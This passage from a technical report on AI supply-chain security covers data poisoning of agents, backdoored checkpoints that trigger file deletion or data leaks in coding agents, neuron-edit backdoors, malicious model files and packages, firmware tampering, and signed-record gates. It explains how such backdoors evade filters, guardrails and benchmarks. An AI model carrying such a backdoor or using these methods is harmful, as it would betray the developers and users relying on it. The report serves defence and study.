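| Direct data poisoning | Some of the recorded sessions | Tool use: 100 samples added to 4,000. Web: 454 added to 45,000 | 97.1% and 99.1% |
| Backdoored base model | The model that the developer downloads | Tool use: 50% of the attacker's training data. Web: 25%. None in the developer's own data | Over 90% and 100% |
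| Environment poisoning | A tool or web page that the teacher agent uses | Tool use: 200 of 4,000 samples. Web: 1,242 of 54,000 | 100% and 91.7% |

The effect of direct poisoning on tool use had a sharp threshold. Forty poisoned samples had no effect, 80 caused leaks in 1% of tasks, and 100 caused leaks in 97%. Compromised agents completed about as many of their real tasks as clean ones, so a developer who watched only task success would not have noticed the attack. With 5% of the data poisoned, a 3-billion-parameter model leaked data in 47% of tasks, while models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters did so in more than 99%.

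In environment poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or tool instead of altering the dataset directly. A teacher agent obeys them, and the recording of its mistake becomes a training example. The web recordings first had to pass two rounds of automated quality checks by other models. Boisvert and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the recordings raised the rate at which student agents obeyed the same instructions from 17% to 100% in the tool-use tasks and from 41% to 91.7% in the web tasks. The trigger is the hidden instruction itself, but this increase shows that the result is not just prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads hijacks its behaviour.

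### Quarantine, source vetting and hashing

The first defence is quarantine, a storage area that training jobs cannot read. New data stays there until someone has checked and released it. Without quarantine, a training job may already have used the data by the time a check fails, though quarantine does not detect anything itself. It requires extra storage and adds some delay, and it fails if engineers can copy data around it or if the data changes between the check and the run. The May 2025 guidance recommends checking data before taking it in and not storing anything suspicious. Keeping a locked copy of suspicious data may still be worthwhile, because investigators need something to trace.

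Developers vet sources to decide which data is worth checking. The agencies advise them to prefer authoritative sources and to ask suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. That wording is weak because a supplier who has never looked for poison can truthfully say they know of none. For sites captured in regular snapshots, the agencies suggest randomising the order in which pages are copied, or holding edits for review before publication. Both measures make an attacker keep a bad edit in place for longer, although a subtle edit may still get past the reviewers.

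For ordinary web crawls, the agencies suggest relying on agreement between sites, for example by accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many of them. This makes poisoning harder but also discards rare data. The agencies advise developers who can't do the necessary checks to avoid web-crawled data for now, though few developers of general-purpose models could do so.

Blocklists help with known bad sites. Zhang and colleagues suggest building them from online forums where opponents of AI announce their poisoning tools. All three of the sources they traced in Common Crawl came from such posts. But they also found 4,353 documents from two sites that nobody had disclosed in the posts they studied, both run by the developer of another tarpit. Those two sites accounted for 88.5% of the tool output they found in the archive.

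The curator records a hash, a type of checksum, for each item at collection. Anyone who later downloads the item recomputes the hash and discards the item if the values differ. This stops split-view poisoning if the curator recorded the hash before the attacker took over the domain. Harmless changes also fail the check, so a dataset of web addresses shrinks as sites resize their images or update their pages.

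Hashing does not protect against malicious Wikipedia edits or planted comments, because they are already in the data when the curator computes the hash. Zhang and colleagues checked the archived output against Common Crawl's own hashes before testing it on filters. The hashes matched because the archive had preserved the deliberately bad data unchanged.

Hashes also help protect data against tampering by intruders and insiders after collection. The agencies recommend a signed database in which entries can be added but not changed. They say a developer should verify the database's certificate whenever a training run opens it and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database. This is one of the few rules in the guidance that a gate could adopt as written.

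### Deduplication, filters and anomaly detection

Developers routinely remove duplicate documents, which works against attackers who copy the same text many times. One home-made tarpit in Zhang and colleagues' study produced 179 archived pages but only 55 distinct documents. Poison Fountain generates new text for each request, and all 14 of its archived documents were different. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, deduplication did not change how much poison survived.

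Quality filters are better at judging a document's format than whether its content is correct. Three people audited a sample of Poison Fountain's output for Zhang and colleagues and found errors, such as broken logic or false facts, in 66.5% of the code. The public filters behind StarCoder2, a code model, kept 93.6% of the poisoned code and 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. For text, the filters behind the C4 dataset kept 50.8% of Poison Fountain's output, while those behind the DCLM dataset kept only 0.1%. But DCLM's filters also removed 99.8% of genuine technical documentation, so the low figure does not mean that they detected the poison.

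Developers can also screen data with guardrail models, which look for harmful content. Boisvert and colleagues tested four of them on poisoned agent sessions. The table gives some of their results alongside those for other filters.

| Check | Test data | Poison caught | Clean data wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 filters | Poison Fountain code | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Granite Guardian | Tool-use sessions, direct poisoning | 0.0% | 0.9% |
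| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Tool-use sessions, direct poisoning | 7.8% | 51.8% |
| AprielGuard | Web sessions, direct poisoning | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| AprielGuard | Web sessions, environment poisoning | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| TraceGuard | Clean images with captions | No poison in the data | 5% to 20% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard raised so many false alarms because it flagged the addresses and card numbers that are common in customer service sessions. AprielGuard's 69.3% is the best result in the table, but it would still have left more than 370 poisoned samples in the web data. In the direct poisoning test, the backdoor began to appear with 225 poisoned samples.

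Anomaly detection looks for data points that differ statistically from the rest, so it works poorly when the poison looks normal. Poison Fountain's text was more predictable to a language model than the genuine web text in FineWeb, so a filter that removes surprising text would remove the genuine text first. Furukawa and Oprea tried several detection methods on their crowdsourced data. Most of the poisoned examples went undetected, and the best method had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of poison that a method catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

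Filters can also remove clean examples by mistake. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned images that removed 5% to 10% of the examples from clean single-source datasets and 20% from a mix of three clean sources. A team with 5,000 expert-written examples can't spare 10% of them, but a pretraining team that already discards most of what it crawls can lose another 10%, unless the losses fall mainly on one subject.

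Even a very good filter would not solve the problem of poisoning at web scale. Suppose that a billion documents include 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean ones. It would flag about 248 poisoned documents and 10 million clean ones. That is too many to read, so the developer would have to delete them unread and would never learn of the attack. An attacker can also respond by planting more poisoned documents. If 1,000 reach the filter, it has to catch 90% of them to leave only 100, the level at which the backdoor in the 2025 study failed. The agencies call web-scale filtering "a best-effort endeavor", which seems fair.

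### What a random sample can show

If automated filters can't recognise poison, people can read a sample of the data. With 250 poisoned documents among a billion, a random sample of a million contains 0.25 of them on average. The probability that it contains at least one is:

1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 22%

To have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document, a random sample must be large enough to contain three on average, which takes about 12 million documents. At 30 seconds each, reading them would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person.

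The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise poison on sight. If they spot only half of the poisoned documents they read, the sample has to double to 24 million. Zhang and colleagues' three human auditors agreed closely about which documents were defective, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But they had a written definition and knew where the documents came from, advantages that someone reading a random web page lacks. Six language models given the same definition agreed much less with the human verdicts, scoring between 0.16 and 0.57, so using them instead of human inspectors would save time but miss a lot.

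Sampling becomes more practical when vetting has narrowed the search. If reviewers have reason to think any poison is in one risky source of 10 million documents, a sample of about 120,000 from that source gives the same 95% chance. If they are wrong about the source, they learn nothing from the sample about the rest of the data.

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for sampling to work well. In the tool-use experiment, 100 poisoned samples among roughly 4,000 produced a reliable backdoor, and a random draw of 120 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. A team could even read the whole set. For agent sessions, reviewers can also list every outside address the agent sent data to and ask what each one is for. Boisvert and colleagues point out that sending data is not malicious in itself, so the reviewer needs to see the user's request as well as the action.

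### Training on subsets

Another approach is to split the data, train a model on each part and compare the results. The May 2025 guidance recommends a version in which several models vote on each answer, because poisoned data may affect only some of them. The guidance gives no detection rates.

The 2025 study suggests that comparing models trained on subsets of the data can miss poison. If a developer randomly splits a dataset with 250 poisoned documents into ten parts, each part gets about 25, well below the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor. All ten small models would probably behave normally, while the full run would still learn the backdoor. Splitting the data by source avoids this dilution when the poison comes from one place. Even then, testers would have to find the trigger to see a difference, since the poisoned models in Hu and colleagues' experiment scored the same as clean ones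 on ordinary benchmarks. Comparing subsets works better for finding data that does visible damage, such as a batch of faulty code that lowers programming scores.

Dilution helps voting, because no single model is trained on enough poison to learn from it. But each model also gets only a tenth of the clean data, and the developer has to run all ten to answer each question. That may be acceptable for a small classifier, but it seems impractical for a frontier model.

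### Criteria for a data gate

The criteria below apply to the gate at the end of data collection. They follow from the evidence above, but the numbers are only starting points.

| Subject | Criterion | If the data fails |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Every file matches the hash from collection, and the database passes its certificate check | Discard the file; if the database fails, abort the run and audit it |
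| Sources | Every source has a named supplier or site, a collection date and a reviewer who approved it | Keep the source in quarantine |
| Filters | The filter catches all of 300 test documents that imitate a stated type of poison | Improve the filter, or stop counting it as evidence |
| Sampling | The sample from each high-risk source gives a 95% chance of finding a stated number of poisoned documents | Enlarge the sample or drop the source |
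| Agent sessions | A reviewer has accounted for every outside address that received data | Remove the session and check others from the same website or tool |

If a filter catches all 300 test documents, the team can be 95% confident that it detects at least 99% of poison of that type. The result is little evidence about other types, so the team should name the type in the file and vary it between runs. The team must also remove the test documents before training. None of the filters with detection rates in the table above would come close to passing this test.

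For the sampling criterion, the team has to write down how many poisoned documents it is trying to rule out and what share of them it expects inspectors to recognise. For a large web dataset, the calculation will often show that the sample is too small to rule out that many. Reviewers can then decide whether to accept the risk, rather than assume the data is clean because inspectors found no poison.

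A single confirmed case should put the run on hold. One poisoned document in a random sample of a million suggests about a thousand in a corpus of a billion, although the true number could be much lower or higher, so deleting only that one would achieve almost nothing. The team should return everything from the same source to quarantine, find out how the document got in, and search for others that came in the same way.

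## Assessing third-party models, software, hardware and suppliers

Developers also get inputs other than data from outside, and reviewers can ask the same four questions about each one: what arrives, what could be wrong with it, what check to run before accepting it, and what that check misses.

| Component | What arrives | What can be wrong | Check before admission | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
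| Model | Weights, settings and sometimes code | Code that runs on loading; altered weights | A weight-only format; comparison with the original weights | A backdoor in the original, or one that looks like ordinary fine-tuning |
| Software | Packages and everything they depend on | Malicious code in a release | Pinned versions from an internal mirror, in an isolated build | Malicious code that nobody has noticed yet |
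| Hardware and infrastructure | Servers, chips and their firmware | Tampered firmware or drivers | Secure boot and firmware measurement | Changes after start-up |
| Supplier | A service and promises about it | A breach, or a careless subcontractor | A security assessment and a contract | Whatever the supplier doesn't know or doesn't report |

### How a model file can run code

A saved model is mostly a long list of numbers, but some file formats, such as Python's built-in pickle format, also store instructions for rebuilding objects in memory. Some objects need a function call to rebuild them, so pickle allows a file to call almost any function on the computer. An attacker can add an instruction that downloads and starts a program as soon as an engineer loads the file, and the model still works normally afterward.

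Scanners look for dangerous instructions in these files but can miss new ways of hiding them. Weight-only formats such as safetensors avoid the problem. A safetensors file has a header that gives the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader copies the numbers into memory and runs no code from the file. A gate can reject other formats, or require engineers to convert the file on an isolated machine first.

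This does not cover code that comes with the model in separate files, which some unusual designs need to run. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack that is entirely in such code, so the weights can be clean when they arrive. While a developer fine-tunes the model on private data, the code searches for random-looking secrets, such as access keys, and trains the model to reveal them when given a trigger. Reviewers should therefore read any accompanying code or replace it with a version from a library they already trust.

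A safe file format also does not protect against altered weights. A backdoor, which Microsoft calls "a conditional instruction" that the model has learned, consists of ordinary numbers in the weights, so a weight-only file can still contain one.

### Poisoned checkpoints for coding agents

Microsoft published several warnings about altered models in November 2026. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) built and measured such an attack in *Kerkoporta*, which shares three authors with *Trained to betray*.

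The researchers fine-tuned two open-weight models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, on about 2,400 recordings of solved coding tasks plus a number of poisoned ones. In a poisoned recording, a trigger word appears in a tool's output and the agent responds with a command that deletes the user's files, leaks everything the user types at the command line, or lets the attacker connect to the machine. Each poisoned recording had a matching clean one without the trigger, which taught the model to misbehave only when the trigger was there. At the higher of the two main poison rates, 1,200 of the 4,800 recordings were poisoned.

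The team then hid the trigger in five public code repositories that were not in the training data. At the higher poisoning rate, the attack's average success rate ranged from 84.1% to 94.8%, depending on the model and command. With half as many poisoned recordings, it ranged from 32.7% to 63.4%. In a test of one command with 240 or fewer poisoned recordings, the attack never worked on these repositories. An attacker who publishes a finished checkpoint can use as many poisoned examples as the attack needs, but one who slips them into somebody else's dataset usually can't. But the number needed varies a lot between set-ups, and it was much lower in the tool-use experiment described earlier.

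Poisoning made the models worse at ordinary coding, which might have given the attack away. A short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks repaired much of the damage in the smaller model:

| 4-billion-parameter model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| After poisoning | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| After 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |

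A developer choosing by the first benchmark would pick the backdoored model over the clean one. The larger model recovered less, but its backdoor also survived. Further training on clean tasks is therefore not a reliable way to remove a backdoor from a downloaded model.

Syros and colleagues also made a version of the backdoor that depends on the harness, the software that gives an agent its tools and carries out its commands. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the backdoor worked in 95.0% of trials when the harness was Claude Code and one particular tool was available. It never worked without that tool or in a different harness. Testers who strip down the harness to save time could miss this backdoor even if they knew the trigger word, so a gate should require tests in the configuration that the developer will use.

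The attack relied on the model mentioning the trigger in its written reasoning, which may help defenders. When the team left those remarks out of the training data, the attack's success rate on the unfamiliar repositories fell to 1.0% for the smaller model and zero for the larger. Monitoring the reasoning is worthwhile for now, but Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked completely benign.

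### What it costs to poison a model

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100, according to *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026). ThreatCluster, a service that tracks security news, reports that ten training examples were enough to plant a backdoor that let an attacker run code remotely.

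*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a similar experiment in more detail. Mada, who works for AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, backdoored five open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from four developers in China, the United States and Canada. Most training runs used 2,500 examples, about a third of them poisoned. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one GPU and cost about $30.

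The models' task was to fix security bugs. When the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, they also inserted a harmless extra line. They did so in all 613 kernel tests and in none of the other 328, and they fixed the bug every time. The true rate of insertion in non-kernel code is therefore probably below 1%. The trigger was the project itself rather than a word, so there was no trigger string for a scanner to find.

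These sums cover only the poisoning. An attacker still has to persuade a developer to download the model, although a good benchmark score and a familiar-looking name would help. But the cost is low enough that reviewers can't assume only a government could afford to put a backdoor in an obscure fine-tuned model.

### Comparing a model with its original

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor in a model without training it. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a method called Lazarus that changes fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a neural network. The researchers chose neurons that rarely activate and reprogrammed them to detect a trigger and output an attacker's command. In one example, the trigger was a change of date. The model behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. Microsoft has not seen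 attackers use the technique.

Lazarus requires write access to the weights, which an attacker could get through a stolen account, a development pipeline or a storage system. A developer's own checkpoints are therefore exposed as well as downloaded ones.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier AI agents can spot such anomalous edits. Reviewers need the original weights to detect them reliably. They subtract each original weight from its counterpart in the received file, then add up the sizes of the changes for each neuron. If the supplier claims to have changed nothing, every difference should be zero. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while a Lazarus edit leaves large changes in a few places.

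The comparison is much less informative about a backdoor added through fine-tuning, as in the work of Syros and colleagues or Mada, because reviewers expect to see broad changes in a fine-tuned model. It also misses any backdoor that was already in the original. The reference copy needs protection too, preferably with a checksum that the developer obtained separately from the file, because attackers can reach the sites that host models. AI agents did so in a July 2026 break-in, described in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

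### Software packages

Engineers install most AI software as packages from public indexes, and each package brings in others. In November 2026, versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 of Microsoft's agent-framework on PyPI, the main index for Python, contained a program that stole credentials, according to *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026). The program targeted access to Microsoft's Azure cloud, Azure DevOps and GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically. The theft happened when Python started, even if the engineer who had installed the package never used it. Such credentials can give an attacker access to the systems where a developer keeps training code, data or weights.

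Attackers can also imitate a trusted product instead of compromising it. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses a Claude Code-branded extension for the code editor Cursor. The extension left a lasting backdoor based on SSH, a standard way to control a computer remotely.

Coding agents add to the problem because they install packages themselves. Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* describes a test in which researchers registered a handful of unclaimed package names. The packages contacted the researchers' server when a machine ran them. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had run one, and a few dozen more machines at large companies and startups followed. Records of which program started each installation pointed to agents such as Claude and OpenAI's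 Codex.

Digital signatures did not stop the best-known attack on a software supplier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that in the SolarWinds case of 2020, attackers inserted a backdoor while the company was building its product. The source code stayed clean, the company signed the finished update with its own certificate, and about 18,000 customers installed it.

Three controls would have helped to different degrees. Pinning limits a build to listed versions whose hashes match. An internal mirror is a company's own store of approved packages, and everyone has to install from it. An isolated build runs without valuable credentials or an open internet connection.

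| Control | agent-framework | Unclaimed package names | SolarWinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning | Keeps out both releases unless someone updates the list | Keeps out any name not on the list | Only delays the update |
| Internal mirror | Works if the attack comes to light before approval | Works, because nobody has approved the package | Little help, since the update came from the real supplier |
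| Isolated build | Leaves little to steal and no easy way to send it | Lets the code run but not contact its owner | Can block contact with the attacker |

A mirror that holds new releases for a week gives other people time to find the malicious ones. It also delays security fixes, so urgent fixes need a faster route with a named approver. The network should enforce these rules, because a written instruction to use the mirror may not stop a coding agent from trying another source when an installation fails.

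### Firmware and the machines that hold weights

Even if a model file is clean, the machine that runs it can compromise the model. In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium warned that attackers could change a model's behaviour through the computer's software and firmware, the built-in software that starts before the operating system. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) summarises the findings. Attackers could use memory controllers, management processors and other devices, but the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. A small change could lead a coding model to choose an unsafe software component or weaken a security check.

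Such an attack can change the copy of the weights in memory without changing the stored file, so the file still matches its checksum.

Secure boot makes it harder to start a machine with tampered software. The first code to run is fixed in the hardware. It starts the next piece of software only if its signature is valid, and that piece does the same for the one after it. Secure boot accepts anything with a valid signature, which can include an old version with a known flaw or malware signed with a stolen key.

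Firmware measurement keeps a record instead of blocking anything. Before each component starts, the machine computes its hash and adds the result to a value in a protected chip:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two values. The final value depends on every component and on their order. Malware that starts later can add to the value but can't restore the value a clean machine would have. A separate computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs that number and the final value and returns them. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. If the final value differs from the expected one, the machine can't join the run.

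Checking firmware measurements at start-up requires knowing the correct values, which is hard if the machine arrived from the manufacturer with tampered firmware and the operator recorded its measurements as normal. Start-up measurement also misses attacks on a running system and any device outside the measured boot chain. AI chips and network cards have their own firmware, so the operator needs to find out whether the measurements include it.

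The earlier example of a run on 100,000 chips would use 12,500 servers with eight chips each. If 99.9% of the servers passed, 12 or 13 would still fail. Servers in a large training run regularly combine their adjustments to the weights, so one tampered machine could affect the whole model. A reasonable criterion is that every server must pass before it joins the run, even though most failures will turn out to be missed updates.

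Attackers often have easier options than tampering with firmware. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on internet-exposed AI systems, including some through LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to different models. The intruders collected credentials, gained lasting access and mined cryptocurrency. A firmware check doesn't address an open gateway, so reviewers also need a list of every service that outsiders can reach.

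### Theft and alteration

Developers usually talk about securing weights in terms of theft. Sabotage leaves different traces because the attacker changes the weights in place instead of copying them out. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, so copying it out takes more than a month if the network allows only one gigabyte an hour to leave. Rewriting ten neurons in a model of that size might involve only about a megabyte of new numbers, none of which has to leave the network.

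Limits on outgoing data do little to stop an attacker from altering a model's weights. The developer has to restrict which people and automated systems can write to them, require a second person to approve changes, and regularly compare each checkpoint with a protected hash. Automated systems are included because an attacker who controls the training pipeline can use its legitimate write access. Poisoned data can also change a model without anyone touching the stored weights.

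RAND's five security levels, which METR's draft framework uses, come from a report on protecting weights from theft. Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that no equivalent framework exists for integrity, meaning freedom from unauthorised changes. Some controls, such as vetting staff and limiting access, help with both, and NIST's guidance covers the integrity of training data. But reaching a RAND level does not show that a developer would notice an altered checkpoint. A gate should require separate evidence, for example an exercise in which testers change a few neurons in a copy of a checkpoint and see whether the normal checks detect the change.

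Banerjee gave direct changes to weights a lower priority than poisoned data, because deleting weights or adding random noise leaves clear signs, such as a sudden rise in loss. Lazarus weakens that argument because it avoids the neurons that the model normally uses, so ordinary test results may not change. Banerjee proposes signed records from training and regular checks of the deployed weights against a reference hash to defend against another attack, in which an intruder swaps the whole model for a poisoned one. The same defence would also work against direct changes to weights. Banerjee suspects that developers in a hurry may skip such checks.

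### Suppliers and contracts

The developer can't inspect everything directly. A cloud company may not let customers examine its firmware, and a data vendor may not reveal its sources. In these cases, reviewers assess the supplier instead, usually through questionnaires, certificates and its record of past incidents. These can show that a supplier has no security programme, but they describe the supplier at one moment and often rely on its own account.

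A contract can make up for some of this. It should say which security measures the supplier must keep in place, whether it may use the developer's data to train its own models, and who is responsible for each part of a shared system. It should also require notice before the supplier changes a model version, a data source or its ownership. A free model from a public site usually comes with no such obligations, so it needs stricter technical checks.

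Audit rights let the developer or an independent auditor verify the supplier's answers. They are more useful if the contract covers technical evidence, such as access logs and firmware measurements, as well as written policies. Large cloud companies rarely let a small customer inspect their buildings, so the customer may have to accept an outside auditor's report. In that case, reviewers should check that the report covers the service and location that the training run will use.

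A contract can require a supplier to list its subcontractors, give advance notice of new ones and apply the same security terms all the way down the chain. Suppliers may still depend on the same vulnerable product. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that in 2023, attackers used a single previously unknown flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a file-exchange program, to compromise more than 2,500 organisations and the data of about 90 million people. Two data vendors that look independent may use the same program, so reviewers should ask which products their most important suppliers have in common.

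The deadline for reporting an incident matters most during a training run. If a supplier waits 72 hours, a developer using 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour spends another $14.4 million on a run it may have to discard. The contract should therefore set a short deadline for a first warning, even if the supplier is still investigating. The warning should identify the affected files by hash and give the earliest date they could have been compromised, so that the developer can restart from the last checkpoint saved before that date.

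## Signed records and bills of materials

A developer who gets such a warning has to find every run that used the affected files. This is quick if each run has a record of its exact input and output files, and if nobody could have edited the record since. An automated gate can use the same records to decide whether to admit a model.

### From a hash to a policy check

The earlier checks use hashes from cryptographic functions such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so a hash identifies a file more reliably than a name or version number. But it doesn't show who published the file.

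A digital signature ties the hash to a signer. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A model usually consists of several files, so the OpenSSF Model Signing format lists every file with its hash and puts one signature over the whole list. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, which can cover weights, settings and datasets. To verify a download, the user's software checks the signature and then recomputes each hash. NVIDIA signs all the models in its NGC catalogue this way, according to a reference in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026).

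Anyone who steals a long-lived private key can sign as its owner. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, reduces this risk with temporary certificates. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the training job proves its identity through a login service and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log, a list whose entries can't be changed once added. If a rogue insider signs a model in the company's name, the signature appears in the log, but the company will notice it only if it monitors the log.

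Such a log typically stores its entries in a tree. It hashes each entry, then joins the results in pairs and hashes each pair, until a single root value remains:

parent = H(left ‖ right)

Changing an old entry changes the log's root hash, so anyone who kept an earlier root can detect the change. Proving that an entry is in a log of *n* entries takes about log₂ *n* hashes, or about 30 for a billion entries.

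*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests that developers put the hashes of their datasets in a log before training starts, so that they can't revise their account of the data later. They could do the same with the pass marks for a gate.

An attestation is a signed statement that someone carried out a given step on given inputs and produced given outputs. In-toto, a widely used framework for attestations, records the hashes of each step's inputs and outputs, so reviewers can check that each step used the output of the previous one. If the training job read a dataset with a different hash from the one the filtering step produced, someone changed or replaced the data in between.

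SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that grades how far a user can trust such records. Build level 1 requires a record of how the software was made. At level 2, the build platform signs the record, and at level 3 it also prevents the build job from forging the record. The levels do not address a producer who deliberately makes malicious software. They also apply to one product at a time, so a level 3 package can depend on packages with no records.

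The last step is a policy check, in which the gate confirms that the attestation lists the expected source, platform and settings. Without this check, a valid signature shows only that someone signed the attestation.

### A fine-tuned model at the gate

Suppose a team downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on 5,000 customer service conversations and submits the result for internal use. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate for such cases. The training pipeline records six kinds of claim as in-toto attestations, signs them through Sigstore and ties them to the hash of the finished model. The table lists the claims and gives examples of rules a gate could apply to them.

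| Claim | What the pipeline records | Example of a rule | Cause of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Dataset names, hashes and sampling method | Every hash is on the data gate's approved list | Someone edited the dataset after approval |
| Code | Training scripts, configuration and their version | A second engineer has reviewed this version | An unreviewed change |
| Environment | Package versions and a hash of the software image in which the job runs | The image contains only approved packages | A package from outside the internal mirror |
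| Settings | A hash of the learning rate, batch size, random seeds and similar choices | The hash matches the approved plan | A setting that differs from the plan |
| Hardware | A hash of the chip type and driver versions | The hash matches an approved configuration | An unapproved driver |
| Run | Start and end times, a checksum of the logs, and hashes of the outputs | The submitted model matches an output hash | Someone replaced or edited the model after training |

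If an engineer corrects a few spelling mistakes in the conversations after they pass the data gate, the hash changes and the model fails the first rule. The gate can't distinguish a harmless correction from an attack, so someone has to review the new version. The settings rule works only if reviewers have the original plan, because they can't recover the learning rate from a hash.

The team also makes claims about the model's release, including its file format, any accompanying code, the results of malware scans and the permissions it needs. The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. Tan and colleagues give the example of a downloaded, unsigned checkpoint in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines it and reports what would fix the problem, such as converting the file to a safe format. If the company loads the file in an isolated environment and the file tries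 to contact an outside server, the gate blocks it.

Tan and colleagues do not assume that every supplier signs its files, so their gate relies on scans and quarantine when signatures are missing. That is realistic for public model sites, but a gate that quarantines most downloads will give reviewers a lot of work. The paper includes a plan to measure delays, false alarms and how often teams ask for exceptions, but reports no results yet.

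### What signed records cost

The overhead of AIBoMGen, a prototype training platform from Ghent University, has been measured. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (*AIBoMGen*, 2026) designed it as a neutral observer that records the training job directly instead of relying on the developer's account. A user uploads a model, a dataset and settings. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and produces a signed bill of materials linked to an in-toto attestation.

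Outsiders can then run four checks:

- the signature on the bill of materials, together with the attestation it refers to
- the attestation alone
- the hash of one file against the attestation
- the hashes of all the files in the platform's storage

The tests ran on one machine with a consumer graphics card. Producing the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, however long the training lasted. This added 3% to a 13-second training job and less than 0.2% to a 231-second job.

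These were small jobs, and larger files take longer to hash. At one gigabyte a second, hashing the 800-gigabyte model in the earlier example would take about 13 minutes, which is still negligible in a 17-day run. Hashing time matters more for repeated fine-tuning because current systems have to measure and sign the whole model again even after a minor update, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025).

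AIBoMGen's larger drawback is its inflexibility. Users can't run their own code, because that code could falsify the record. The prototype accepts only approved TensorFlow workflows for classification and regression, which rules out the custom software that frontier developers use. Vandendriessche and colleagues conclude that the platform reliably detects changes to files, which is expected because it compares their hashes. They discuss types of attack and countermeasures in their security evaluation but give no detection rates. They acknowledge that a poisoned dataset in a valid format would pass the platform's checks.

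### Old evidence for a new model

A genuine test record can describe the wrong model, because repeating every test is expensive and teams often reuse old results after a small change. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) presents a gate that checks whether old evidence still applies. It accepts a result only if an authorised signer produced it for the current deployment, under the current rules, from inputs whose hashes haven't changed, and within a time limit. The paper compares this gate with two simpler ones. One releases a model when every scheduled test has passed, and the other also looks for valid signatures but doesn't check who signed or which version they tested.

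| Fault or manipulation | Scheduled tests only | Signatures only | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness result from an old dataset | Released | Released | Held |
| Evidence from another deployment | Released | Released | Held |
| Result edited after signing | Released | Held | Held |
| Model team signs its own test | Released | Released | Held |
| Expired evidence | Held | Released | Held |
| Rules changed before release | Released | Held | Held |
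| High-risk system submitted as low-risk | Released | Released | Held |
| Required test missing | Released | Held | Held |
| Change to an input that nobody declared | Released | Released | Released |

The full gate held eight of the nine scenarios and took about 42 microseconds per record. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla designed both the gate and the scenarios, so the result shows that the checks work as intended but not how well the gate would work against an attacker who had studied it.

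The ninth case is common in practice. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 changes to 714 public projects that use Data Version Control, a tool that repeats a step only when one of its declared inputs changes. The tool avoided 83.4% of the work, but in 3.3% of changes it reused a result after the code or settings behind it had changed. This happened at least once in 31% of the projects, and evaluation steps were the most prone to it. A manual check of 40 cases confirmed a missing dependency in 36 and found that the change had plausibly altered the result in 14.

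One project was the model that values homes for property tax in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024, its maintainers corrected a line in the evaluation script that had capped estimated values at 1 instead of setting 1 as the minimum. The project hadn't declared the script as an input, so the tool would have kept the old evaluation, and a gate would have accepted it. The replay found outdated results in 83 of the 264 changes before the maintainers declared their scripts in August 2024, and in none of the 141 changes afterward.

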